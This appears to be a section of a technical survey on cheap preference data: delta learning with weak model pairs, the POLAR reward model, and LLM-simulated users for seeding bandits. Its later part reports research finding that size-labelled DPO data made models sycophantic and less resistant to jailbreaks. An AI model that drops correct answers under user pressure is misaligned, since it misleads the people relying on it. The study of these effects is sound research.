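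### The hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether such pairs can improve a model that is already better than both authors. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the model to improve. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y^+)>\mu(x,y^-)$ for which two things hold:

- The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ can already do, so training $M$ to imitate it does not help, and may hurt.
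- Preference training on the pair nevertheless improves $M$ beyond the level of the chosen answer.

The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. The hypothesis is only that some pairs work, so a pair that fails does not refute it. Its practical value depends on how often a simple labelling rule produces pairs that work.

Geng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. First, they took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer from a model rated near or above the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Second, they had the 8B model answer 50,000 prompts and labelled its answers as preferred over the 3B model's.

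| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| DPO on the weak UltraFeedback pairs | 64.5 |
| Imitating the chosen answers in those pairs | 56.1 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The contrast between DPO and imitation on UltraFeedback is large, but the gains over the untrained model are small, and half a point on an average of eight benchmarks could partly be noise. The reversed pairs make the result more convincing because they contain exactly the same text, and swapping the labels turned a small gain into a small loss. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model judge, so only the second test provides evidence about labelling by model size.

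### Replacing the labels in Tülu 3

The more impressive result came from modifying the full-scale training recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose preference data includes answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored these answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, with no scoring. This eliminated the labelling cost and cut the computation for generating answers to about 6% of the original.

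| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks | Chosen model's own average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | |

About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers. The best size-labelled pairs raised the score on it from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that benchmark, those pairs and the original data tie at 66.1. This still supports the main claim, since the aim was to match the expensive data.

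The Llama pair is clearer evidence than the best pair that a student can overtake its teachers. In the best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the student went from 31.2 to 42.6, so on mathematics the student was learning from a stronger model. In the Llama pair, the chosen model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the student scored 76.0 before training and 81.5 after.

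Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the best pairs. It agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. If GPT-4o was right whenever the two disagreed, about one in five of the size rule's labels was wrong. DPO gives every pair equal weight at the start of training, so the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones and leave about 61% of the training signal. That is enough to learn from, as long as the wrong labels don't all favour the same irrelevant feature.

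### How large a gap, and how good a winner

To find out which pairs work best, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's final score rose with the average gap between the two models' ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Weak answers could match it because both datasets had gaps beyond the point where a larger gap stops helping.

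The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when it was low. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than the student, gave a smaller gain than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers predicted. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the student, using a better one helped little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat imitation of the 72B model, although the student had already imitated strong answers in an earlier stage and may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

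The student got worse when trained on either of two datasets, which paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or the 14B model. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO taught the student to avoid good behaviour. Anyone designing such a dataset therefore has to consider the quality of the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones.

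Cai and colleagues studied the effect of the rejected answers separately. Every chosen answer in their programming data passed its tests and every rejected one failed, so model size played no part in the labels. Students with 7 to 72 billion parameters performed better after training when the rejected answers came from smaller models than when they came from the student itself. A 14B student solved 63.3% of problems with rejected answers from a 1B model, compared with 59.7% with its own. They suggest that a student's own failures are often near misses, so similar to a correct solution that DPO has little difference to learn from.

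In a further test, Cai and colleagues moved the rejected programs to unrelated prompts and shuffled their code, and the results were still better than with meaningless text of the same length. Part of the benefit must therefore come from general differences between the two sets of answers, rather than from comparing two answers to the same question.

### Why two misleading teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input consists of $d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its true label is 0 or 1 depending on which side of a plane the input falls. A vector $\theta^*$ at right angles to the plane represents the truth. The student and the two teachers are vectors too, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from $\theta^*$, and teachers with 70% and 60%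 accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen one, $y_c$, and the other teacher's is the rejected one, $y_r$. The student maximises $\log p(y_c\mid x)-\log p(y_r\mid x)$, and each gradient step adds a multiple of $(y_c-y_r)\,x$ to its vector. When the teachers agree, the step is zero. Averaged over all inputs, the steps point along the difference between the teachers' directions:

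$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's accuracy towards 70%. But the component of $v$ along the truth is $\cos 54°-\cos 72°=0.59-0.31=0.28$, which is positive. It would be positive for any two teachers of unequal accuracy, however bad both were.

The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. These do the most harm when they point the same way as the student's own error. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three angles, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ for the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ at right angles to the truth. Training helps if

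$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_v)>0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, about 0.096 in this example. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's errors. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the second term is usually tiny for randomly drawn teachers. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

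However, the improvement can be very small. If the student vector has length 1 and all three models err in directions at right angles to one another, adding $\lambda v$ to the student raises its accuracy to a peak of 80.2%, when $\lambda$ is about 0.08. Beyond 0.16 the student is less accurate than when it started, and at $\lambda=1$ its accuracy is 71%. With unlimited training its accuracy approaches 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore explains why the direction can be right, but not why Tülu's average rose by six points.

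The theorem's weakest assumption is that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many mistakes. In this example, $\kappa$ would reach zero if about a quarter of the better teacher's error pointed in the same direction as the student's and none of the weaker teacher's did. The theorem also uses a simplified loss whose gradient doesn't shrink during training, and it predicts that a larger gap always gives a larger gain. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't follow this prediction.

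### A direction without a stopping point

An experiment in the same paper shows what happens when training pushes a model too far in one direction. Geng and colleagues defined the quality of an answer as its number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer before they trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
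|---|---|
| Imitating answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

This experiment supports the hypothesis very clearly, but the method works very badly for training a model to use headings, because the model made nearly every word a heading.

The model can't learn from these pairs when to stop adding headings, because "three headings are ideal" and "more headings are always better" predict the same labels. If the implicit reward is $w$ per heading, the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(w)$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows. Even a small $w$ can have a large effect. With $\beta=0.1$ and $w=0.2$, the predicted chance that three headings beat two is only 55%. But by the definition of the implicit reward, each extra heading multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{w/\beta}=e^2$, or about 7.4, so ten extra headings multiply it by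 nearly 500 million.

Like DPO, imitation can overshoot. When the model imitated answers with nine headings, it ended up writing 24.6. But imitation data at least contains the intended number, while a preference pair of answers with two and three headings gives no information about five or fifty.

A preference pair in which an answer with three headings beats one with ten would indicate an upper limit on headings. A judge could supply such a pair, just as PRIMT's judge can let an anchor lose, but a rule that ranks answers by model size can't, because the larger model's answer wins even when it has too much of something. This hardly matters for correct arithmetic, since an answer can't be too correct, but it does matter for length, detail and confidence, where the best amount is somewhere in the middle.

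### Adoption in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of fully open language models, made delta learning a standard training stage. They built preference data for its reasoning models from 200,000 prompts, using Qwen3 32B to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones (*Olmo 3*, 2025). One reason was that published reasoning was available from few open models at the time, so there was no large pool of answers for a judge to rank.

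Further imitation of Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 worse, and DPO on the same answers made it better on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 32B before DPO | 32B after | 7B before DPO | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
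| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 |

Qwen3 32B scored higher than the 32B student on most of these benchmarks before DPO, so this result does not test whether a student can learn from weak winners. It does show that a student can learn from the contrast between answers when imitating a good model no longer helps. The developers also found that stopping early was important, and they tuned the amount of preference data. Both are what one would expect if the pairs indicate which way the student should change but not how far.

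Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) found that preferred answers from a weak model can also work for training reasoning. They trained an 8B model to prefer a 7B model's answers to a 3B model's, without checking whether the answers were correct. It did about as well as a model trained on verified right and wrong answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using stronger models to write the preferred answers improved results on science and programming but barely changed those on mathematics, the subject of the training data.

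In one control, Lee, Zhou and their co-authors took right and wrong solutions from a single model and labelled the wrong ones as preferred. The student's mathematics score still rose slightly above its starting value of about 71.1%. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But a wrong solution would usually contain worse reasoning too, so some of the gain may be a general effect of DPO that has little to do with which answer is better. Geng and colleagues saw no such gain when they reversed their labels.

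### Rewarding the author instead of the answer

When one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, the labels record who wrote what. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the chosen author writes answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the rejected author does. Given answers $a$ and $b$, one from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the chosen author wrote $a$:

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right).$$

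This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. A learner with unlimited data would therefore reward whatever the model that wrote the chosen answers does more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. That includes better reasoning and every other habit, harmless or harmful, in which the two models differ.

The same risk arose with RL-SaLLM-F, where a reward model could learn to recognise generated trajectories. For language models there are measurements. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen author's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected author's, a guess based on that feature alone matches the label with probability

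$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points predict 70% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. On school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features such as bold text, but not length. It scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and essentially always for another.

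OLMo 2 1B improved by an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on answers written by many models and labelled by a judge. When pairs of models from one family rewrote the answers and the labels were based on model size, the average change was −0.14. The models trained on the rewritten answers were better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones but did worse on the benchmarks, which suggests that they had learned to recognise which model wrote each answer.

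These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data on OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8). The width of the gap probably doesn't explain the difference, since wide gaps worked well in the Qwen 2.5 experiments. Student size is a more plausible explanation, as a 1B model may learn formatting more easily than reasoning, but Curci and colleagues also got poor results with 7B and 8B students. Most of those students were finished chat models, while Geng and colleagues' large gains came on models that had not yet had preference training. Training the same students on both sets of pairs would help to explain the difference.

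Taking answers from more models weakens the link between style and label. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier, without using a judge. Compared with using a single pair of models, this increased the average gain for three of four student models, in one case from 0.82 to 2.00 points, and slightly reduced it for the fourth. The results remained well below those from judged data.

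### Habits that no single pair reveals

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced sycophancy to this kind of data. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models gave in. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Its DPO data combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a GPT judge. Training on the size-labelled pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped.

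Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, abandoned correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the students gave in. Yet Blank and colleagues found no example of this behaviour in the data. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious answer pairs did not help, which suggests that the tendency is spread thinly across the whole dataset and can't be detected by reading individual answers.

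Safety tests by Geng and colleagues give similar but less clear evidence. After training on data that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to the 1.5B model's, the student's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The chosen model was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one, which would explain the fall. But resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, where the chosen model was more resistant. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that the datasets share may be partly responsible.

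Testing the two models before they generate any data is a precaution that takes only a few thousand questions, but it covers only the habits that someone thinks to test. Another option is to train the student on data from each pair of models separately, then merge the resulting changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with three pairs of small models in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. Merging improved Qwen3 8B by 6.8 points on reasoning tests, 2.1 more than the best single pair, while training on data from all the pairs together did worse than the best single pair. They did not test whether merging also weakens habits such as giving in to the user.

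## Training a reward model to tell policies apart: POLAR

A reward model trained on pairs labelled by model size can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of how good the answer is. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this recognition the training task. In its method, POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), the reward model first trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of unranked text from many language models. It learns to score two samples from the same policy as closer than samples from different policies. It then learns from 150,000 ranked examples which differences matter to people.

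The generated text therefore doesn't have to be good, bad or better than anything else. It only has to come from policies that differ.

### Building the triples

Each pre-training example begins with a prefix, the opening 1 to 1,024 tokens of an ordinary document. A program picks two policies at random from a pool. The first policy continues the prefix twice and the second continues it once, each time for up to 4,096 tokens. The first policy's two continuations become the reference and the positive sample, and the second policy's continuation becomes the negative sample.

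The pool contains 53 base models, which only continue text; 53 chat models, which follow instructions; and 78 checkpoints saved while training a single base model. Base models and checkpoints generated 3.56 of the 3.6 trillion tokens, so nearly all the data consists of continued documents rather than answers to questions. When a policy got stuck repeating itself, Dou and colleagues shortened the repetition but kept some of it, because a tendency to loop helps distinguish policies.

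### What the contrastive loss teaches

Let $r(p,a,y)$ be the score of a candidate $y$, given the prompt $p$ and the reference $a$. If policy A wrote $a_1$ and $a_2$, and policy B wrote $b$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,a_1,a_2)-r(p,a_1,b)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the candidate from the same policy as the reference taking the place of the one the judge preferred. The network reads the prompt, the reference and the candidate as one sequence, so it needs a reference to score a candidate, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only the prompt and the candidate.

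Dou and colleagues justify the task with a result about reinforcement learning. Language model training usually penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$r(p,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid p)}+\text{constant},$$

which has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. Any target policy thus implies a reward, and a model that can measure the difference between policies might serve any criterion. This motivates the method, but it doesn't prove that the contrastive loss produces the right reward.

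With a large pool and a flexible enough network, the ideal score has the same form as with pairs labelled by model size, except that the reference now identifies the author. Up to a constant, it is the logarithm of

$$\frac{\text{probability that the reference's author writes } y}{\text{probability that another policy in the pool writes } y}.$$

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a reward model that learns to prefer real image captions to altered ones. Quality affects this ratio only if the policy that wrote the reference differs in quality from other policies.

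Suppose the author answers a question correctly 80% of the time and opens with "Certainly!" 60% of the time, while the rates for the other policies are 50% and 5%. If the two habits are independent, a correct answer without "Certainly!" scores $\ln(0.8/0.5)+\ln(0.4/0.95)=-0.40$. A wrong answer with it scores $\ln(0.2/0.5)+\ln(0.6/0.05)=1.57$. The wrong answer scores higher, as it should, because it is more likely to come from the same author.

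Such habits are common. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words made little difference, so word choice alone usually identifies the model. Accuracy was lower for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, at 59.8%, where guessing would score 25%. POLAR's pool includes many closely related models like these, so some triples probably require more than recognising a characteristic phrase.

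### Tying difference to quality

For fine-tuning, annotators ranked three answers to each prompt. The best answer serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the same loss as in pre-training. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version, POLAR-7B, took half an hour on 16 processors, whereas pre-training it took 175 hours on 912.

The paper gives two accounts of where the three answers came from. According to the main text, one policy wrote all three, which would remove most clues about authorship. According to the appendix, most prompts came from public datasets with two answers each, and a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the third. In that case, the strong model's answer was probably often the reference, and similarity to its style could still have predicted the ranking.

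Dou and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the number of r's in "strawberry". The reference is "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." One candidate gives the same number in slightly different words, and another gives 2. POLAR-7B scores them −1.34 and −9.93. The difference of 8.59 corresponds to a 99.98% chance that the first is better.

The model card for *POLAR-7B-Base* repeats the test with a reference that also spells out the word letter by letter. Putting the two sets of scores side by side shows how much the reference's style matters:

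| Candidate | Short reference | Reference that spells out the word |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Spells out the word, correct | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells it out, counts two, answers three | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells it out, counts three, answers two | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Short and wrong | −9.52 | −10.82 |

The longer candidates use digits in the first test and number words in the second. Both correct answers beat every faulty one, whichever reference the model is given. But the short correct answer scores 7.4 points lower with the longer reference. It then beats an answer of "two" by only 0.43 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance that it is the better answer.

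### Predicting preferences

In the preference test, the reward model received the top-ranked answer to a question as its reference and had to pick the better of the second- and third-ranked answers. The questions came from the public benchmark RMB and from real users. POLAR-7B was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, a conventional reward model almost four times its size.

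Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting network, InternLM2.5, on the same ranked examples without POLAR pre-training, once with references and once without them. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the 7B versions in some of the twelve categories.

| Category | POLAR-7B | No pre-training | No pre-training, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 81.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
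| Creative writing | 85.5 | 86.8 | 65.8 |
| Question answering | 80.3 | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Chat | 79.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Coding | 68.4 | 64.5 | 59.2 |
| Harmlessness | 77.7 | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Brainstorming | 72.3 | 79.9 | 76.1 |
| All twelve categories | 76.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 |

The paper's abstract highlights an improvement on STEM questions from 54.8% for earlier reward models to 81.0%. Most of that gain comes from giving the reward model a reference. Pre-training adds 3.6 points, which is probably three questions, since the STEM percentages all match fractions of 84. Across all categories, pre-training adds nothing for the 7B model and 1.4 points for the smaller POLAR-1.8B.

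Pre-training alone isn't enough either. Before fine-tuning, POLAR-1.8B was right 66.3% of the time, about the same as a general-purpose OpenAI model that measures how similar two texts are (65.5%).

### Training policies, with and without the generated data

Pre-training mattered more when the reward model was used to train a policy. Dou and colleagues trained four chat models on 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. They compared POLAR with several conventional reward models, of which the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM did best. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

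| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 56.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 70.47 |

Simply imitating the references worked much less well. The two smaller models tested, InternLM3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended slightly below their starting scores, and Qwen 2.5 32B rose to only 65.82.

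The ablation on InternLM3 8B measures what the generated data contributes:

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked examples only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Ranked examples and references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pre-training added 3.15 points with the small reward model, about half of the total improvement, and 2.42 points with the large one, about a third. The small reward model with pre-training also beat the large one without it. This is the best evidence in the paper that the unranked text is useful.

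However, at 7B, about 85% of the gain from pre-training came from seven benchmarks for general chat and instruction following, which mostly rely on language models as judges. Coding, reasoning and knowledge scores each rose by less than a point, and mathematics by 1.4 points. A policy that writes more like GPT-4o may score higher with such judges partly because of its style.

The ablation also doesn't show whether the contrastive task itself helped, because pre-training POLAR-7B added 3.6 trillion tokens to the 4 trillion its starting network had already been trained on. A fairer control would train that network on the same text with ordinary next-word prediction, then fine-tune it on the ranked examples.

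It is also unclear how many labels pre-training saves, because every version in the ablation used all 150,000 examples. Dou and colleagues contrast those 150,000 with 15.1 million for WorldPM and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But elsewhere in the paper they give the Skywork figure as 80,000 pairs, which would mean that POLAR used more labels than Skywork-Reward-8B. Training the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with and without pre-training, would answer the question directly.

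### Why the two tests disagree

At 7B, pre-training did not improve preference accuracy but did produce a better policy. A plausible explanation, which Dou and colleagues did not test, is that pre-training on text from 184 policies, including half-trained ones, helps the reward model score unfamiliar answers. A preference test uses a fixed set of answers that resemble the fine-tuning data, but during reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing and may produce answers unlike any that the annotators ranked.

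*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar disagreement when comparing language model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests but were not generally better at training policies. Policies trained with them fell by an average of 130 Elo points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with the immediate judges. Preference accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether seeding has helped, at least when the differences are small.

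### What the scaling results cover

To see how POLAR scales, Dou and colleagues pre-trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters $N$ and fitted the validation loss as

$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}.$$

The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.989. A model ten times larger has about 9% lower loss, since $10^{-0.0425}=0.91$. A similar fit for computation predicts that loss falls by about 8% for every tenfold increase.

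This loss measures only how well the model tells policies apart. Reward models of just two sizes were used to train policies, and the larger one was also pre-trained on almost four times as much data. POLAR-7B produced better policies than POLAR-1.8B in all four cases, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. But in the ablation, pre-training helped less at 7B than at 1.8B, so there is no evidence yet that larger reward models benefit more from the generated data.

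### When closeness to a reference means quality

Suppose we could rate answers on a single quality scale and reward each one for being close to the reference. If the reference is at 7, an answer at 6 correctly beats one at 3, but it also wrongly beats one at 9, which is further from the reference. Closeness gives the right order only when the reference is at least nearly as good as the candidates and the candidates differ mainly in quality.

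In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a much cruder measure of closeness, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference and penalises answers that are too short. On about 900 prompts with human votes, BLEU agreed with people more than 72% of the time when a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference. With references from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement was only 69.5% with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU also did badly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can be written very differently.

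A good reference is useful even without a learned reward model. On four benchmarks, BLEU rewards raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 that Chang and colleagues got with a conventional 8B reward model.

POLAR can be less sensitive to wording than BLEU, at least in a published example about summarising the novel *Dune*. One candidate copies the reference but replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and wizards. It scores −7.71, while a completely different summary that is accurate and witty scores −6.92. However, an exact copy of the reference scores 0.47, so an equally good original answer scores far lower than a copy. During training, this could make a policy's answers less varied.

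In POLAR's fine-tuning, the reference is always the best of the three answers, so the training never covers a candidate that is better than the reference. The reference is also always the best answer in the preference test. But nobody checks the references during policy training, and some will contain mistakes. If a reference gives the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the reward may favour policies that repeat it. The four models that write the references probably make different mistakes, so some of these errors may cancel out. Dou and colleagues don't compare the trained policies with these models, so it is unclear whether a policy can outperform them.

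References also cost money to produce. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference written for a different prompt can work if the reasoning is similar, and they suggest using several references for open-ended questions. Using several would also make it less likely that one author's style determines the reward.

### Later work

There seems to be no independent evaluation of POLAR yet. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model trained with POLAR-7B as the main source of reward on open-ended questions, but that model comes from the same laboratory as POLAR.

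Two later methods also learn a reward from unranked text, without needing as many policies as POLAR. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on web documents to prefer a document's real continuation to continuations from other documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text produced steady gains on two reward model benchmarks. POLAR-7B used about 300,000 times as much text, but the results don't show whether the two methods are equally good at training policies.

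Li and colleagues tried to remove the author's style from the comparison by changing one fact in a caption, such as the colour of a fence, and training the reward model to prefer the original. A reward model trained instead to prefer human captions to a model's captions scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would give about 50%. Their most useful training data came from the policy itself. They used automatic checks to label the policy's own attempts, then retrained the reward model on them. The retrained model was better at selecting captions without invented objects, even though it scored lower on every reward benchmark.

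## Simulated user preferences as starting data, and how much error they can carry

A new recommendation system usually already has its options, such as articles, products or versions of an email, but it has no record of who likes what. The language model therefore supplies the preferences by guessing what a person would choose, given a description of them. Some guesses will be wrong, and if enough are, the system would do better with no starting data.

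### Bandits and regret

A contextual bandit is a program that repeatedly takes in some information about a user (the context), picks an option for them, and receives a reward for that option, such as a click. It gets no data on how the user would have responded to the other options. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

Regret is the reward lost while the bandit learns: the total that the best choices would have earned, minus the total that the bandit earned. Suppose the best email would get 10% of donors like this one to donate, and the bandit sends one that would get 6% to donate. That choice adds 0.04 to the expected regret. A bandit with no data picks almost at random, so its regret rises fastest at the start.

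A standard algorithm called LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features $x$, which describe the user and the option. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^\top x+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the estimated reward, based on the learned weights $\hat\theta$. The second is a bonus for uncertain options, scaled by a constant $\alpha$. The bonus shrinks as the bandit adds data to $A$, a running record of the features in that data. Starting data therefore changes the bandit's estimates and reduces its uncertainty about them.

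### Letting a language model answer for the users

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, introduced the idea of training a bandit on simulated choices before it meets a real user. Their method has five steps:

1. A program invents users by sampling features such as age, location and income, and describes each user in words.
2. A language model takes on the role of one user, reads two options and picks one.
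3. The program repeats this for other pairs, in both orders, and turns each option's number of wins into a reward.
4. The bandit trains on the invented users and their rewards as if they were real.
5. The bandit goes into use and keeps learning from real responses.

When Alamdari and colleagues instead asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each option, the average scores were almost the same for every option. Comparing pairs brought out clearer differences. They also prove that counting wins ranks the options correctly, provided the language model answers as the user would. If a user would respond to option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and to option $j$ with probability $p_j$, and a coin toss settles ties, option $i$ wins with probability

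$$\tfrac12(1+p_i-p_j).$$

An option with a 30% response rate should therefore beat one with a 10% rate 60% of the time. An option's expected number of wins against all the others rises with its response rate.

Asking in both orders lets any bias towards one position cancel out, whereas RL-SaLLM-F discards pairs with contradictory answers.

When there are many options, the program samples only some of the pairs and stores each preference separately. The bandit then chooses between two options at a time. Researchers call this a sleeping bandit because the other options are unavailable.

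### Charity emails and vaccines

In the first experiment, a charity had to choose one of four email styles for each donor: formal, emotional, informative or personal. GPT-4o generated 1,000 fictional donors and their "true" preferences. Other language models then simulated those preferences to produce the bandit's starting data.

The second experiment used real people's answers to a conjoint survey, which asks people to choose between two or more options whose attributes vary at random. Their choices show how much each attribute matters. In this survey, 1,970 Americans each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin and other attributes. The bandit trained on 10,000 simulated respondents before predicting the real choices.

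The table shows how much lower regret was after 1,000 real choices for a bandit with starting data than for one without it. In the email experiment, GPT-4o made the "real" choices.

| Source of the starting preferences | Charity emails | Vaccine survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Small | 17.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 20.3% |
| Similarity between user and email texts | 6.4% | |

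The email experiment shows only that smaller language models can partly predict GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is an upper limit, because GPT-4o generated both the simulated and the "true" preferences. The vaccine survey is much better evidence, and the choice of language model made almost no difference there.

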